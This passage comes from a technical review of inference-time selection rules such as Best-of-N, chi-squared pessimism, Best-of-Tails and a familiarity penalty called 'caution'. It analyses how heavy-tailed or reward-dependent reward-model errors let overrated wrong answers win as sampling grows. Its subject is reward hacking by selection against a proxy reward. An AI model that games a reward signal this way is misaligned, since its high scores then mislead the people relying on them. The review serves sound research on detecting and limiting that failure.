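At a beta of 0.001, the approximation for Soft Best-of-N gives 25,001, while the exact figure is 1.40. When most responses already score near the maximum, even a greedy rule can't move far from the base model by favouring them. With the exact figures, the linear weights have the better bound only if ε is above about 0.45, nearly half the scale. Inference-Time Pessimism with its threshold behaves almost like Soft Best-of-N here, with slightly more distortion.

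The bounds don't establish that pessimism is warranted when many responses score near the top. Best-of-Tails may still work well, since a rule between two extremes can outperform both for other reasons, but experiments would need to test this.

Even if the bounds were exact, another gap would remain because the analysis treats ε as a fixed number unrelated to κ. Whether a high score is reliable depends on the reward model's errors among the top-scoring responses, and κ describes only how many such responses there are.

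### The tail of the errors

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study the errors directly. They assume that each score is a bounded true reward plus a random error independent of that reward, and ask what an extremely high score implies about the true reward.

There are two ways to explain such a score: a good response with a moderately large error, or a bad response with an even larger one. The answer depends on how much rarer the larger error is. If correct answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

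(odds before seeing the score) · (density of the error at s − 1) / (density of the error at s)

Suppose 10% of the base model's answers are correct. The table shows the chance that an answer is correct, given its score, for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavy tail in the usual sense, so extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve.

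| Score | Bell-curve errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 23% | 12% |

If errors in the score follow a bell curve, each further unit of error is less likely by a growing factor, so an extreme score is plausible only if the answer is correct. Under a Laplace distribution, that factor is constant, so a score of 20 is no better evidence of a correct answer than a score of 3. Under Student's t, an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, so an extreme score is almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

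Best-of-N returns higher scores as N grows, so its accuracy eventually follows the columns of this table from top to bottom. Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy keeps improving with bell-curve errors, levels off above the base model's average with Laplace errors, and returns to the base model's average with heavy-tailed errors. In this setting, restraint only lowers accuracy under bell-curve errors. Under Laplace errors, additional draws waste computation but do no harm, so a limit on N or on the rule is needed only with heavy-tailed errors.

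How soon the decline begins depends mainly on how heavy-tailed the errors are. With half the answers correct and Student's t errors, the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Changing the scale of the errors from 1 to 3 barely affects these figures.

Gui and colleagues also simulated Best-of-N with up to 512 draws, uniformly distributed true rewards, and six levels of correlation between score and true reward. With Gaussian or Laplace errors, the true reward of the selected response never clearly fell as the number of draws increased. With Student's t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom, it eventually fell at every level of correlation. A more accurate reward model delayed the drop but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and reduced the later drop in true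 reward from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

### When bad responses have the noisiest scores

The assumption that errors are independent of the true reward matters a great deal, because if the scores of bad responses vary more than those of good ones, Best-of-N can do worse than a random choice even when errors are normally distributed. Gui and colleagues prove that when the spread of such errors depends on the true reward, the true reward of the chosen response approaches the level with the widest spread as N grows. This happens because, at extreme scores, a wider spread outweighs any fixed difference in average score.

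In the worst result from their simulations of this case, true reward peaked at 4 draws, then fell by 1.94 standard deviations by 512 draws, to below the base model's average. Best-of-N also declined in a simulation where the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good average ranking does not rule out this failure.

Real reward models show signs of this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each problem in a large collection of maths and programming tasks. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more.

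The crossover formula given earlier estimates how many draws it takes for the top wrong score to catch up with the top correct one. In the earlier example, with averages 1 apart and spreads of 1 and 1.5, it took about 7 draws. If the reward model separates the averages by 2 instead, it takes about 3,000, because the formula squares the difference in averages inside an exponential.

The crossover can be far from the point where accuracy peaks. With averages 1 apart and spreads of 1 and 1.3, the formula gives a crossover at about 260 draws. But if half the answers are correct, accuracy peaks at around 15 draws and doesn't fall below the base model's 50% until about 3,500 draws.

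### Failures on public candidate pools

To see how often such failures occur, Gui and colleagues used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. It covers five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science questions, general exam questions, coding and instruction following. They paired each task with 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations.

For each combination, they measured the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four top-scoring responses in each pool minus the accuracy of all 32, averaged over prompts. A negative value means that the top-scoring responses are less accurate on average than a random pick from the pool. The tail excess was negative for only six combinations, all on the coding task.

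| Reward model | Correct program ranked above a wrong one | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
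| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

The wrong programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation, but less likely to include examples or checks. The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −13 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

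These results are weaker evidence for the importance of tails than they may seem. Four of the six reward models ranked correct programs above wrong ones less than half the time, and the other two barely did better than chance. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown that all six were unreliable. The pools are also too small to show errors that occur once in thousands of draws.

A second test used larger pools, with 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. None of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy with more draws when it was given both the question and the answer. One did show a clear decline when it was given only the answer, with accuracy on the competition problems peaking at 4 draws and falling 6 points by 256. The decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question can't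 be the whole explanation. Gui and colleagues suggest the changed chat format as another possible cause.

They then used the tail excess to limit N. They split the prompts for each combination in half and measured the tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they chose the N that worked best on that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

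On the six failing combinations, this cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 draws. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points, since most needed no cap. A version of Soft Best-of-N that uses ranks instead of raw scores, tuned on the same halves, gained 9.2 points on the six and 0.68 points over all 65, so the cap had no clear advantage in accuracy. But the cap restrains selection only where the audit found a problem, and elsewhere Best-of-N can still return its top candidate.

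### Scores without an upper limit

The theories of Inference-Time Pessimism and Best-of-Tails both assume a fixed maximum score. Without one, a KL penalty can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which Zhang and colleagues build on, shows that if the scores have a heavy tail in the usual sense, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

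Suppose a score above s occurs with probability e^(−√s). A score of at least a million then has a probability of about e^(−1,000). A policy that returns such a response once in 10,000 times raises the average score by about 100, at a KL divergence of only 0.1. If it instead returns a response scoring at least 100 million once in 100,000 times, the average rises by about 1,000 at the same KL divergence. A limit on the chi-squared divergence would rule out both policies, because even the first has a chi-squared divergence of more than 400 digits.

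Best-of-N can't reach such responses with a realistic number of draws. Zhang and colleagues prove that its average score rises at most in proportion to

(log N)^(1/θ)

where θ describes the tail of the scores: 2 for a bell curve, 1 for an exponential tail, and less than 1 for heavier tails. In the example, θ is ½. The top score is typically around 85 with 10,000 draws and around 190 with a million. They conclude that Best-of-N avoids the most severe form of the problem.

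This limits only how far the score can rise. Gui and colleagues prove that the true reward returns to the base model's average for a class of errors that includes those with θ below 1. Under best-of-N, the true reward can therefore fall while the score slowly rises.

It is unclear how often current reward models have such tails. Zhang and colleagues note that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed, in the usual sense, on prompts like those they were trained for, so for one set of experiments they made the tails heavier artificially. In another set, they used deliberate attacks on a reward model, where extreme scores are a more realistic concern.

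### What the scores alone can show

The tail of the scores shows how much selection can change the average score and how quickly the top score will rise with more draws. For example, if the top hundred responses all score between 0.98 and 0.99, choosing among them can change the average very little. The tail can't show whether the higher-scoring responses are better.

Two pools of responses can have the same scores but need opposite rules, depending on which responses are correct. Suppose half of the responses have scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The table shows the accuracy of Best-of-N when all the correct responses are in the first group and when they are all in the second.

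| Draws (N) | First group correct | Second group correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 71% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 27% | 73% |

At 10,000 or more draws, an operator should avoid the highest scores in the first case and trust them in the second. Any estimate based only on scores, including the Hill estimate, is the same in both cases. Yano and colleagues point out more generally that Best-of-N can keep improving even if the overall score distribution has a heavy tail, as long as correct responses dominate that tail.

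The public pools suggest the same limit in practice. Gui and colleagues tested how well three measures predicted where a cap on N would help. Given one case where the cap clearly helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess ranked them correctly 98% of the time, pairwise accuracy did so 97% of the time, and the spread of the top scores did so 36% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. All three figures are uncertain because the cap clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases. The test did not include the Hill estimate, which requires a known maximum score that the reward models lacked.

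The choice of scale is a problem for the Hill estimate. Squaring every response's distance from the maximum preserves the ranking, so Best-of-N picks the same response, but the estimate of κ exactly doubles. The tail excess doesn't change because it depends only on ranks.

A method can work without labels by assuming which scores belong to correct responses. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to a prompt's scores as the draws come in, and treat the one with the higher average as the correct responses. If the other curve is wider, their method computes the crossover and stops once it has passed that number of draws, but never before 32. With a reward model that was often prone to reward hacking, this improved on Best-of-N where hacking occurred and used fewer draws. But the assumption is false if the second group in the table is the correct one. The method would then stop at about 260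 draws, where Best-of-N is still less accurate than a single draw, even though Best-of-N would overtake a single draw after about 3,500.

With some labelled responses, an operator can examine the errors more directly. Gui and colleagues suggest taking the responses known to be bad and plotting the logarithm of the share that score above each level. The line gets steadily steeper if the errors follow a bell curve, becomes straight if they follow a Laplace distribution, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed.

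Even this can't rule out errors too rare to appear in the sample. Gui and colleagues prove that results from any finite pool are compatible with a later decline, because a very small share of heavy-tailed errors barely changes the early results but eventually dominates the highest scores. In the earlier three-answer example, the overrated answer came up once in 20,000 draws, so a labelled pool of 256 responses would contain it only about 1% of the time.

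## What have head-to-head comparisons found?

Two sets of experiments have compared Inference-Time Pessimism with Best-of-N on the same prompts. Huang and colleagues ran the first when they introduced Inference-Time Pessimism, and Hsu and colleagues ran the second to test Best-of-Tails. In both, pessimism protected against a weak reward model but lost some of the benefit of a good one. The size of that loss is less clear because it depends on how each group set beta and, in the second set, on a term missing from the formula.

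### The original experiments

Huang and colleagues tested five base models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, 512 competition problems from MATH, and about 200 multiple-choice questions in college maths and chemistry from the MMLU exam collection. They generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and scored them with up to four reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters), GEMMA-RM (2 billion), LLAMA-RM (3 billion) and ARMO-RM (8 billion). They took 50 random subsets of N responses from each pool, ran both rules on every subset, and averaged the results.

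In the main comparison, both rules had a budget of 8,192 draws per prompt. Best-of-N always used all of them, while pessimism used the beta that gave the best result. The table shows how much each rule changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), with standard errors.

| Task | Rule | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimism | 0.9% ± 0.9 | 5.6% ± 0.9 | 12.0% ± 0.9 | 12.4% ± 0.9 |
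| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6% ± 1.1 | 4.1% ± 1.1 | 12.1% ± 1.0 | 13.1% ± 1.0 |
| MMLU | Pessimism | −0.7% ± 4.8 | 14.3% ± 5.2 | 24.5% ± 5.6 | 21.1% ± 5.6 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6% ± 5.5 | 7.6% ± 6.1 | 25.4% ± 6.1 | 16.2% ± 6.4 |
| MATH | Pessimism | 3.4% ± 3.8 | 18.4% ± 4.0 | 41.5% ± 4.3 | 26.7% ± 4.0 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3% ± 4.0 | 15.4% ± 4.3 | 41.7% ± 4.4 | 21.7% ± 4.2 |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If the base model answers 80% of questions correctly, a 12% gain raises that to about 90%.

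On GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, Best-of-N with Phi-3-Mini did worse than a single sampled response, and pessimism prevented this drop. With LLAMA-RM, Best-of-N and pessimism performed practically equally on all three tasks. The MMLU results are too noisy to support strong conclusions because the test has few questions.

Huang and colleagues published similar tables for three of the other base models, bringing the total to 44 comparisons. Sorting them by reward model shows a clearer pattern than any single table. The last column is the average difference between the two rules' gains, which is positive when pessimism gained more.

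| Reward model | Pessimism ahead | Best-of-N ahead | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 | 0 | +7.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | 10 | 1 | +2.3 |
| LLAMA-RM | 4 | 7 | −0.5 |
| ARMO-RM | 4 | 7 | −1.3 |

The remaining OASST comparison is a tie. Best-of-N fell below the base model in nine of the eleven comparisons with OASST and in none of the 33 others. Pessimism fell below it in three comparisons, all with OASST and all by less than one standard error. So pessimism did protect against this decline, but at 8,192 draws the protection was needed only with OASST, the weakest of the four reward models.

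Most of the individual differences are small compared with their uncertainty. Only six of the 44 exceed twice their combined standard error, if we treat the two results in each comparison as independent. Five of these favour pessimism, all with OASST. The sixth favours Best-of-N, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 64% with ARMO-RM, compared with 53% for pessimism. This test is somewhat too strict because both rules answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences. Huang and colleagues conclude that pessimism tends to do better on average but that many of the differences are not statistically significant.

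They also compared the two rules on 128 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a stronger language model judged whether each response was better than one from the base model. Judging was expensive, so they used five subsets per prompt instead of 50. The results were too noisy to show which rule did better.

### A tuned beta against a fixed N

The comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned only that rule. They chose the best beta for pessimism but fixed N at 8,192 for Best-of-N, where reward hacking should be worst. They also don't describe using a separate set of prompts to choose beta. If they chose it on the test questions, that would slightly inflate pessimism's result.

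The published figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Best-of-N with a single draw is just the base model, so its change in accuracy is zero, and an operator who tuned N could always avoid a loss. The next table shows the five clear wins for pessimism and how much of each remains if Best-of-N can use either one draw or 8,192.

| Base model and task (all with OASST) | Lead over Best-of-N at 8,192 draws | Lead over the better of 1 and 8,192 draws |
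|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 30.5 | 10.3 |

Over all eleven comparisons with OASST, the average lead drops from 7.1 to 1.6, and over all 44 comparisons, it drops from 1.9 to 0.5. These leads are upper limits, because some N between 1 and 8,192 may do better than both. With OASST on GSM8K, for example, Best-of-N's accuracy rose with N before it fell. Huang and colleagues say that pessimism and Best-of-N with a well-chosen N perform similarly.

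A fixed N of 8,192 is still a plausible choice, because an operator with no labelled answers can't tell where accuracy peaks and may well assume that more draws are better. The first column of the table shows how much accuracy the operator can lose this way with a bad reward model.

The tuning of beta was also incomplete, which put pessimism at a disadvantage. At a small enough beta, the rule returns the same response as Best-of-N, either because only the top response has a positive weight or because the program accepts nothing and falls back on the Best-of-N choice. A perfectly tuned beta should therefore never do much worse than Best-of-N at the same N. But with ARMO-RM, pessimism at its best beta trailed Best-of-N by more than 10 points for Mistral-7B on both GSM8K and MATH. The smallest beta tested was probably still too large. That would fit with the program accepting a response within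 8,192 draws on every prompt and at every beta, since with a beta close to zero it should sometimes have accepted none.

The range of beta values may also have been too narrow at the cautious end. A very large beta reproduces the base model, so the best beta should be at least as accurate as that model, yet pessimism lowered accuracy by 1.9% for Phi-3-Small on MATH with OASST.

The deficits with ARMO-RM are therefore evidence that a plausible-looking range of betas can be too strict for a good reward model, but they don't show that the rule can't match Best-of-N. This difference matters to an operator only if they can find the right beta, which takes labelled examples or a good estimate of the reward model's error.

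### The comparison with Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues compared four rules: Best-of-N, Soft Best-of-N, Inference-Time Pessimism and Best-of-Tails, which adjusts its level of pessimism to the scores on each prompt. They tested 36 combinations, using the same four reward models, the same three tasks with checkable answers, and three of the same base models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B). They drew subsets of 1 to 1,024 responses from a pool of 4,096 per prompt and averaged the results over 10 trials.

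They also tested open-ended instructions, using 805 prompts from the AlpacaFarm collection. The base model was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, and another reward model, trained on human preferences, stood in for the true reward.

The curves have a similar shape in many of these combinations. All four rules improve at first. As N grows, Best-of-N and Soft Best-of-N reach higher scores, but their true reward starts to fall. Pessimism avoids this fall, but its score and true reward stop rising early. Best-of-Tails often reaches a higher true reward than pessimism and avoids the decline of the optimistic rules.

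The advantage doesn't hold in every case. Hsu and colleagues name one combination for each of three outcomes, and two of these also appear in Huang and colleagues' tables.

| Combination | Result for Best-of-Tails | Gain from pessimism in the original tests | Gain from Best-of-N in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GEMMA-RM, MATH | Better than all the other rules | 46% ± 8 | 47% ± 9 |
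| Llama-3-3B, LLAMA-RM, MMLU | About equal to Best-of-N | 47% ± 10 | 44% ± 11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GEMMA-RM, GSM8K | About equal to pessimism | Plotted only | Plotted only |

The original tests used up to eight times as many draws and a tuned beta, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But in the first row, where Best-of-Tails did best, the original pessimistic rule had only matched Best-of-N. A new rule that beats both there would be a real improvement, and it would be useful to know the margin.

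Hsu and colleagues report their accuracy results only as plots, without a table of accuracies or standard errors. Readers can see which curve is higher, but they can't calculate how many of the 40 combinations Best-of-Tails wins or whether its lead is larger than the noise. Hsu and colleagues also don't state which beta they used for the main plots. They wrote in March 2026 that code would follow soon, but as of early December there appears to be no public code or revised version of the paper.

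Hsu and colleagues also tested how the rules respond to their settings, using GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B, ARMO-RM and 1,024 draws. They first varied beta from 1 down to 0.001. At the largest values, Soft Best-of-N, pessimism and Best-of-Tails behaved almost identically because all three were close to a random pick. At smaller values, Soft Best-of-N approached Best-of-N, while pessimism remained stable. They then fixed beta at 0.01 and varied the pivot, the setting that determines which prompts Best-of-Tails treats as heavy-tailed. Best-of-Tails behaved like Soft Best-of-N with a large pivot and like pessimism with a small one, as the formula implies.

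### The missing threshold

The stability of pessimism at small betas is odd because the original rule becomes greedy as beta approaches zero, so it should have approached Best-of-N too. The formulas by Hsu and colleagues omit the threshold, which may explain this stability.

Their proofs use the weight 1 + r̂(y)/beta, rescaled to sum to 1. They introduce the rule with the simpler weight r̂(y)/beta, but beta then cancels out in the rescaling.

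With a beta of 0.1 in the earlier example of five responses scoring from 0.2 to 1.0, the original rule returns the top response 70% of the time, and the version with the added 1 returns it 31% of the time. That version can never exceed 33%, the share the top response would get if the weights were proportional to the scores (1.0 out of a total of 3.0).

There is a simple way to express the difference. Let m be the average score on a prompt, and suppose no score is negative. Rescaling 1 + r̂(y)/beta so that the weights average 1 gives

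1 + (r̂(y) − m) / (beta + m)

When every response scores above the threshold, the weight under the original rule is

1 + (r̂(y) − m) / beta

Leaving out the threshold has the same effect as adding the average score, m, to beta. In the example, m is 0.6, so setting beta to 0.1 gives the original rule with a beta of 0.7, and setting it to 0.001 gives the original rule with a beta of 0.601. The strictness hardly changes, however far the operator lowers beta.

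The effect on a larger pool can be severe. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score of the returned response rises above the base model's average when there are plenty of draws.

| beta | With the threshold | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
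| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 | 0.20 |

Best-of-N gains 0.56 standard deviations with two draws and about 3.2 with 1,024. Without the threshold, pessimism never gains as much as Best-of-N does with two draws, and it reaches about nine-tenths of its small maximum gain within ten draws.

Such a rule improves accuracy little even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 10% of the responses are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0.5. The average score is 0.55, and no response can become more than 1/0.55 times as likely as it was under the base model, so accuracy can't exceed about 18%. At a beta of 0.05, the original rule always returns a correct response given enough draws.

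These numbers depend on where the scores lie on the scale. If the average were 0.1 instead of 0.5, with the same standard deviation, the ceiling would be about one standard deviation instead of 0.2 standard deviations. The original rule doesn't depend on this, because adding a constant to every score raises the threshold by the same amount.

If the experiments used the formula as printed, the missing threshold could account for most of the early levelling-off at small betas. The test with varying betas suggests they did, since the original rule's gain in the bell-curve example rises from 0.1 to 2.6 standard deviations over the same range. This evidence isn't conclusive, because accuracy can remain stable while scores rise. Only the code could settle the question. The shift Hsu and colleagues mention in their proof would not restore the threshold, because they require the shift to be zero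 or positive, and with positive scores it has to be negative.

Some levelling-off would remain in any case, since Huang and colleagues also saw it with the threshold in place. But the second set of experiments can't establish how early a well-tuned version of the original rule levels off.

This problem doesn't affect the comparisons of Best-of-Tails with Best-of-N and Soft Best-of-N. Best-of-N has no threshold to leave out, and Soft Best-of-N's exponential weights keep the same proportions when every score shifts by the same amount. The comparison with pessimism is less informative. Best-of-Tails also lacks a threshold, but on most prompts its weights rise more steeply than linear ones. In the bell-curve example with a beta of 0.01, its gain is about 0.4 standard deviations at an α of 1.5, twice that of the linear weights. It could therefore beat this version of pessimism by favoring high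 scores more strongly on every prompt, even if adapting to individual prompts doesn't help. A fairer test would include the original pessimistic rule at several betas and a version of Best-of-Tails with the same α for all prompts.

A method can sample directly from a pool and still keep the threshold. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) adapts the pessimistic rule to a setting where a second model scores safety. The program discards every response below a safety cutoff and returns a fallback, such as declining to answer, if none is left. Otherwise, it finds the threshold at which the weights of the remaining responses average 1 and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. This keeps the original formula but avoids the accept-or-reject step.

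### Later verdicts on the original rule

Two 2026 papers judge the original rule more harshly than the paper that introduced it. Yu and colleagues call it "overly conservative in practice". They accept that its accuracy doesn't fall as N grows, but say that for most base models and reward models it struggles to beat Best-of-N with the best N. Sriraman and Block go further and write that a well-tuned Best-of-N mostly outperformed it, either giving better answers or needing fewer draws for equally good ones.

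Neither verdict is based on a new test of the chi-squared rule. Sriraman and Block describe experiments by Huang and colleagues to motivate a theoretical analysis. The main experiments by Yu and colleagues compare their own method, called caution, with Best-of-N but not with the chi-squared rule.

Adam Block co-wrote the paper that introduced the rule and both papers that criticise it, so the criticisms aren't independent of each other. He knows the original experiments well and has little reason to disparage his own earlier work, although both later papers also propose a replacement for the rule.

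The published figures better support the claim that pessimism rarely beats a tuned Best-of-N by much than the claim that Best-of-N mostly wins. At a fixed N of 8,192, pessimism was ahead in 28 of the 44 comparisons. If Best-of-N is allowed to use a single draw instead, pessimism loses most of its average lead but is still ahead in 25. A full search over N would probably reduce that number further, and the original paper described the outcome as "similar". Whether Best-of-N mostly wins depends on results at intermediate values of N, which Huang and colleagues show only as curves.

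The ARMO-RM results for Mistral-7B are the strongest evidence that the pessimistic rule is too cautious, because it clearly left correct answers unselected there. With LLAMA-RM, the average difference was only half a point. Hsu and colleagues describe the rule as too conservative across a wider range of cases, but it is hard to tell how much of that finding is due to the missing threshold.

### What the tests leave out

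All the base models and reward models in both sets of experiments date from 2024 or earlier and have at most about 8 billion parameters. Newer reward models may make fewer of the errors that hurt Best-of-N with OASST, which would reduce the benefit of pessimism. But stronger base models may produce wrong answers that are harder to recognise, so it isn't safe to extrapolate in either direction.

The choice of tasks matters more for the theory, because nearly all the results concern right-or-wrong questions, the exceptional case in which a well-tuned Best-of-N should be close to optimal anyway. Near-equal results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that the methods would perform similarly on essays, advice or mathematical proofs. The two tests on open-ended instructions don't settle the matter, because the AlpacaEval result was inconclusive and the AlpacaFarm test used a single small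 base model, a reward model as the judge, and the formula without the threshold.

The experiments also can't show how the rules handle very rare responses. Every subset came from a fixed pool of about 20,000 responses in the first set and 4,096 in the second, apart from AlpacaFarm, which had 12,600. A wrong answer that the base model gives once in 100,000 draws would be missing from about 82% of the larger pools and 96% of the smaller ones. If it did appear, resampling would draw it far more often than the base model does. The main danger in the theory, a very rare answer with a very large scoring error, is therefore mostly absent from these tests, as is the equally rare excellent answer that a pessimistic rule might pass over.

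## Can pessimism target only the suspicious responses?

A penalty on distance from the base model can't separate a careful solution from nonsense when both are equally rare and have the same score. A penalty on individual scores might. For each response y, the program computes a measure of doubt, α(y), and returns the response with the highest value of

r̂(y) − beta · α(y)

Suppose typical answers score 0.5 and get no penalty, while a careful solution and a nonsense answer both score 1. If the penalty is 0.2 for the careful solution and 0.8 for the nonsense, their adjusted scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The program then returns the careful solution whenever it is sampled, however rare it is. But if the careful solution's penalty is 0.6, its adjusted score is 0.4, which is below that of any typical answer. The rule therefore rejects fewer good responses than a distance penalty only if α is reliably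 higher for overrated responses than for good ones.

### Unfamiliarity as a measure of doubt

Yu and colleagues, who consider Inference-Time Pessimism too conservative, use unfamiliarity as the measure of doubt. Their method, caution, works as follows:

1. The base model answers up to 5,000 training questions from GSM8K. Nobody needs to mark the answers.
2. The first ten layers of the reward model turn each question and answer into a list of numbers, its internal features. A second, simpler network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these features.
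3. For a new response, α(y) is the squared difference between the predictor's output and the actual features. It should be small for responses like those in the training set and larger for others.
4. The program rescales the scores and the errors so that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, subtracts the penalty and returns the response with the highest result.

Each response takes about as much extra computation as scoring it does, so the total grows linearly with N, whereas the total for Jinnai and colleagues' similarity rule grows with N².

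Curiosity methods in reinforcement learning add a bonus to the reward where a predictor makes large errors, and caution turns that bonus into a penalty. Curiosity methods have to keep retraining the predictor as the learner explores, whereas caution requires training it only once.

### Results with up to 512 draws

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and a small OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then used it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard as well. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. "Penalty alone" means returning the most familiar response regardless of its score.

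| Task | Rule | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Best-of-N | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Caution | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Best-of-N | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
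| BigBench-Hard | Caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution is more accurate than Best-of-N by 3.3 points at the peak and by 9.6 points at 512 draws. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative, and the second compares caution's peak with Best-of-N's final accuracy. They also describe caution as improving steadily with N, although its accuracy ends 1.5 points below its peak.

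The penalty alone comes within about a point of caution on GSM8K and beats it on the other two tasks. Most of the gain therefore comes from preferring familiar responses, and the reward model's score adds little accuracy or reduces it. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, caution at 512 draws is less accurate than Best-of-N at its best N.

Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K. They label the settings from 0 to 1, where 1 means the penalty alone, so the setting appears to be the penalty's share of a weighted average. If so, 0.8 corresponds to a beta of 4. They repeated the sweep with a randomly initialised network in place of the reward model's layers, as in random network distillation, a curiosity method.

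| Penalty's share | Best N, caution | Best N, random features | N = 512, caution | N = 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

With random features, a stronger penalty limits the decline at 512 draws but lowers the peak. With the reward model's features, both the peak and the result at 512 draws improve as the penalty's share rises to 0.8. On this task, caution therefore reduces the loss from pessimism rather than shifting it.

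The two predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the training error of the simpler ones but ended lower, at 80.2% and 78.4% compared with 81.3–82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses, so those responses no longer stand out. An operator therefore needs some labelled answers to choose a predictor and can't rely on training error.

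In an appendix, Yu and colleagues compare caution with chi-squared selection and Soft Best-of-N on GSM8K. They report that caution resisted the decline better, and that combining it with either rule was about as stable as caution alone. They plot these results without listing accuracies, and their table of settings gives no beta for the chi-squared rule, so the comparison doesn't show how a well-tuned version of that rule would have done.

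### Wrong answers or badly formatted ones?

The GSM8K prompt required answers to end with four hash signs and the number. In one example, about the difference in weight between two people's laundry, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 gives 50 pounds instead of 100 and leaves out the required ending. Caution moves it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer with the required ending moves from 976th place to first.

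Yu and colleagues print six responses in full. The three that score well under the reward model are all wrong and lack the required ending, while the three that score well under caution are all correct and include it. We therefore can't tell from these examples whether caution detects bad reasoning or just a missing ending. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer, and that the penalty at least filters out those in the wrong format.

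The BigBench-Hard results also suggest that the predictor responds to format. A predictor trained on grade-school maths has little basis for identifying sound reasoning in other subjects, but it can detect a familiar layout. Best-of-N ended with an accuracy of 1.7%, which is lower than random guessing should achieve, since many of the questions have only a few possible answers. The top-scoring responses may often have lacked an answer that the grader could read.

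Rejecting unreadable answers is useful, but a program can do that without a second network by checking for the required ending. A comparison with Best-of-N restricted to correctly formatted responses would show how much pessimism adds beyond this check.

The tests also provide little evidence about good responses lost to pessimism, because the reward model was weak. Best-of-N lost accuracy on all three tasks, so almost any restraint would have helped. Those losses would be easiest to see with a reward model whose top scores are usually right, like the larger ones in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

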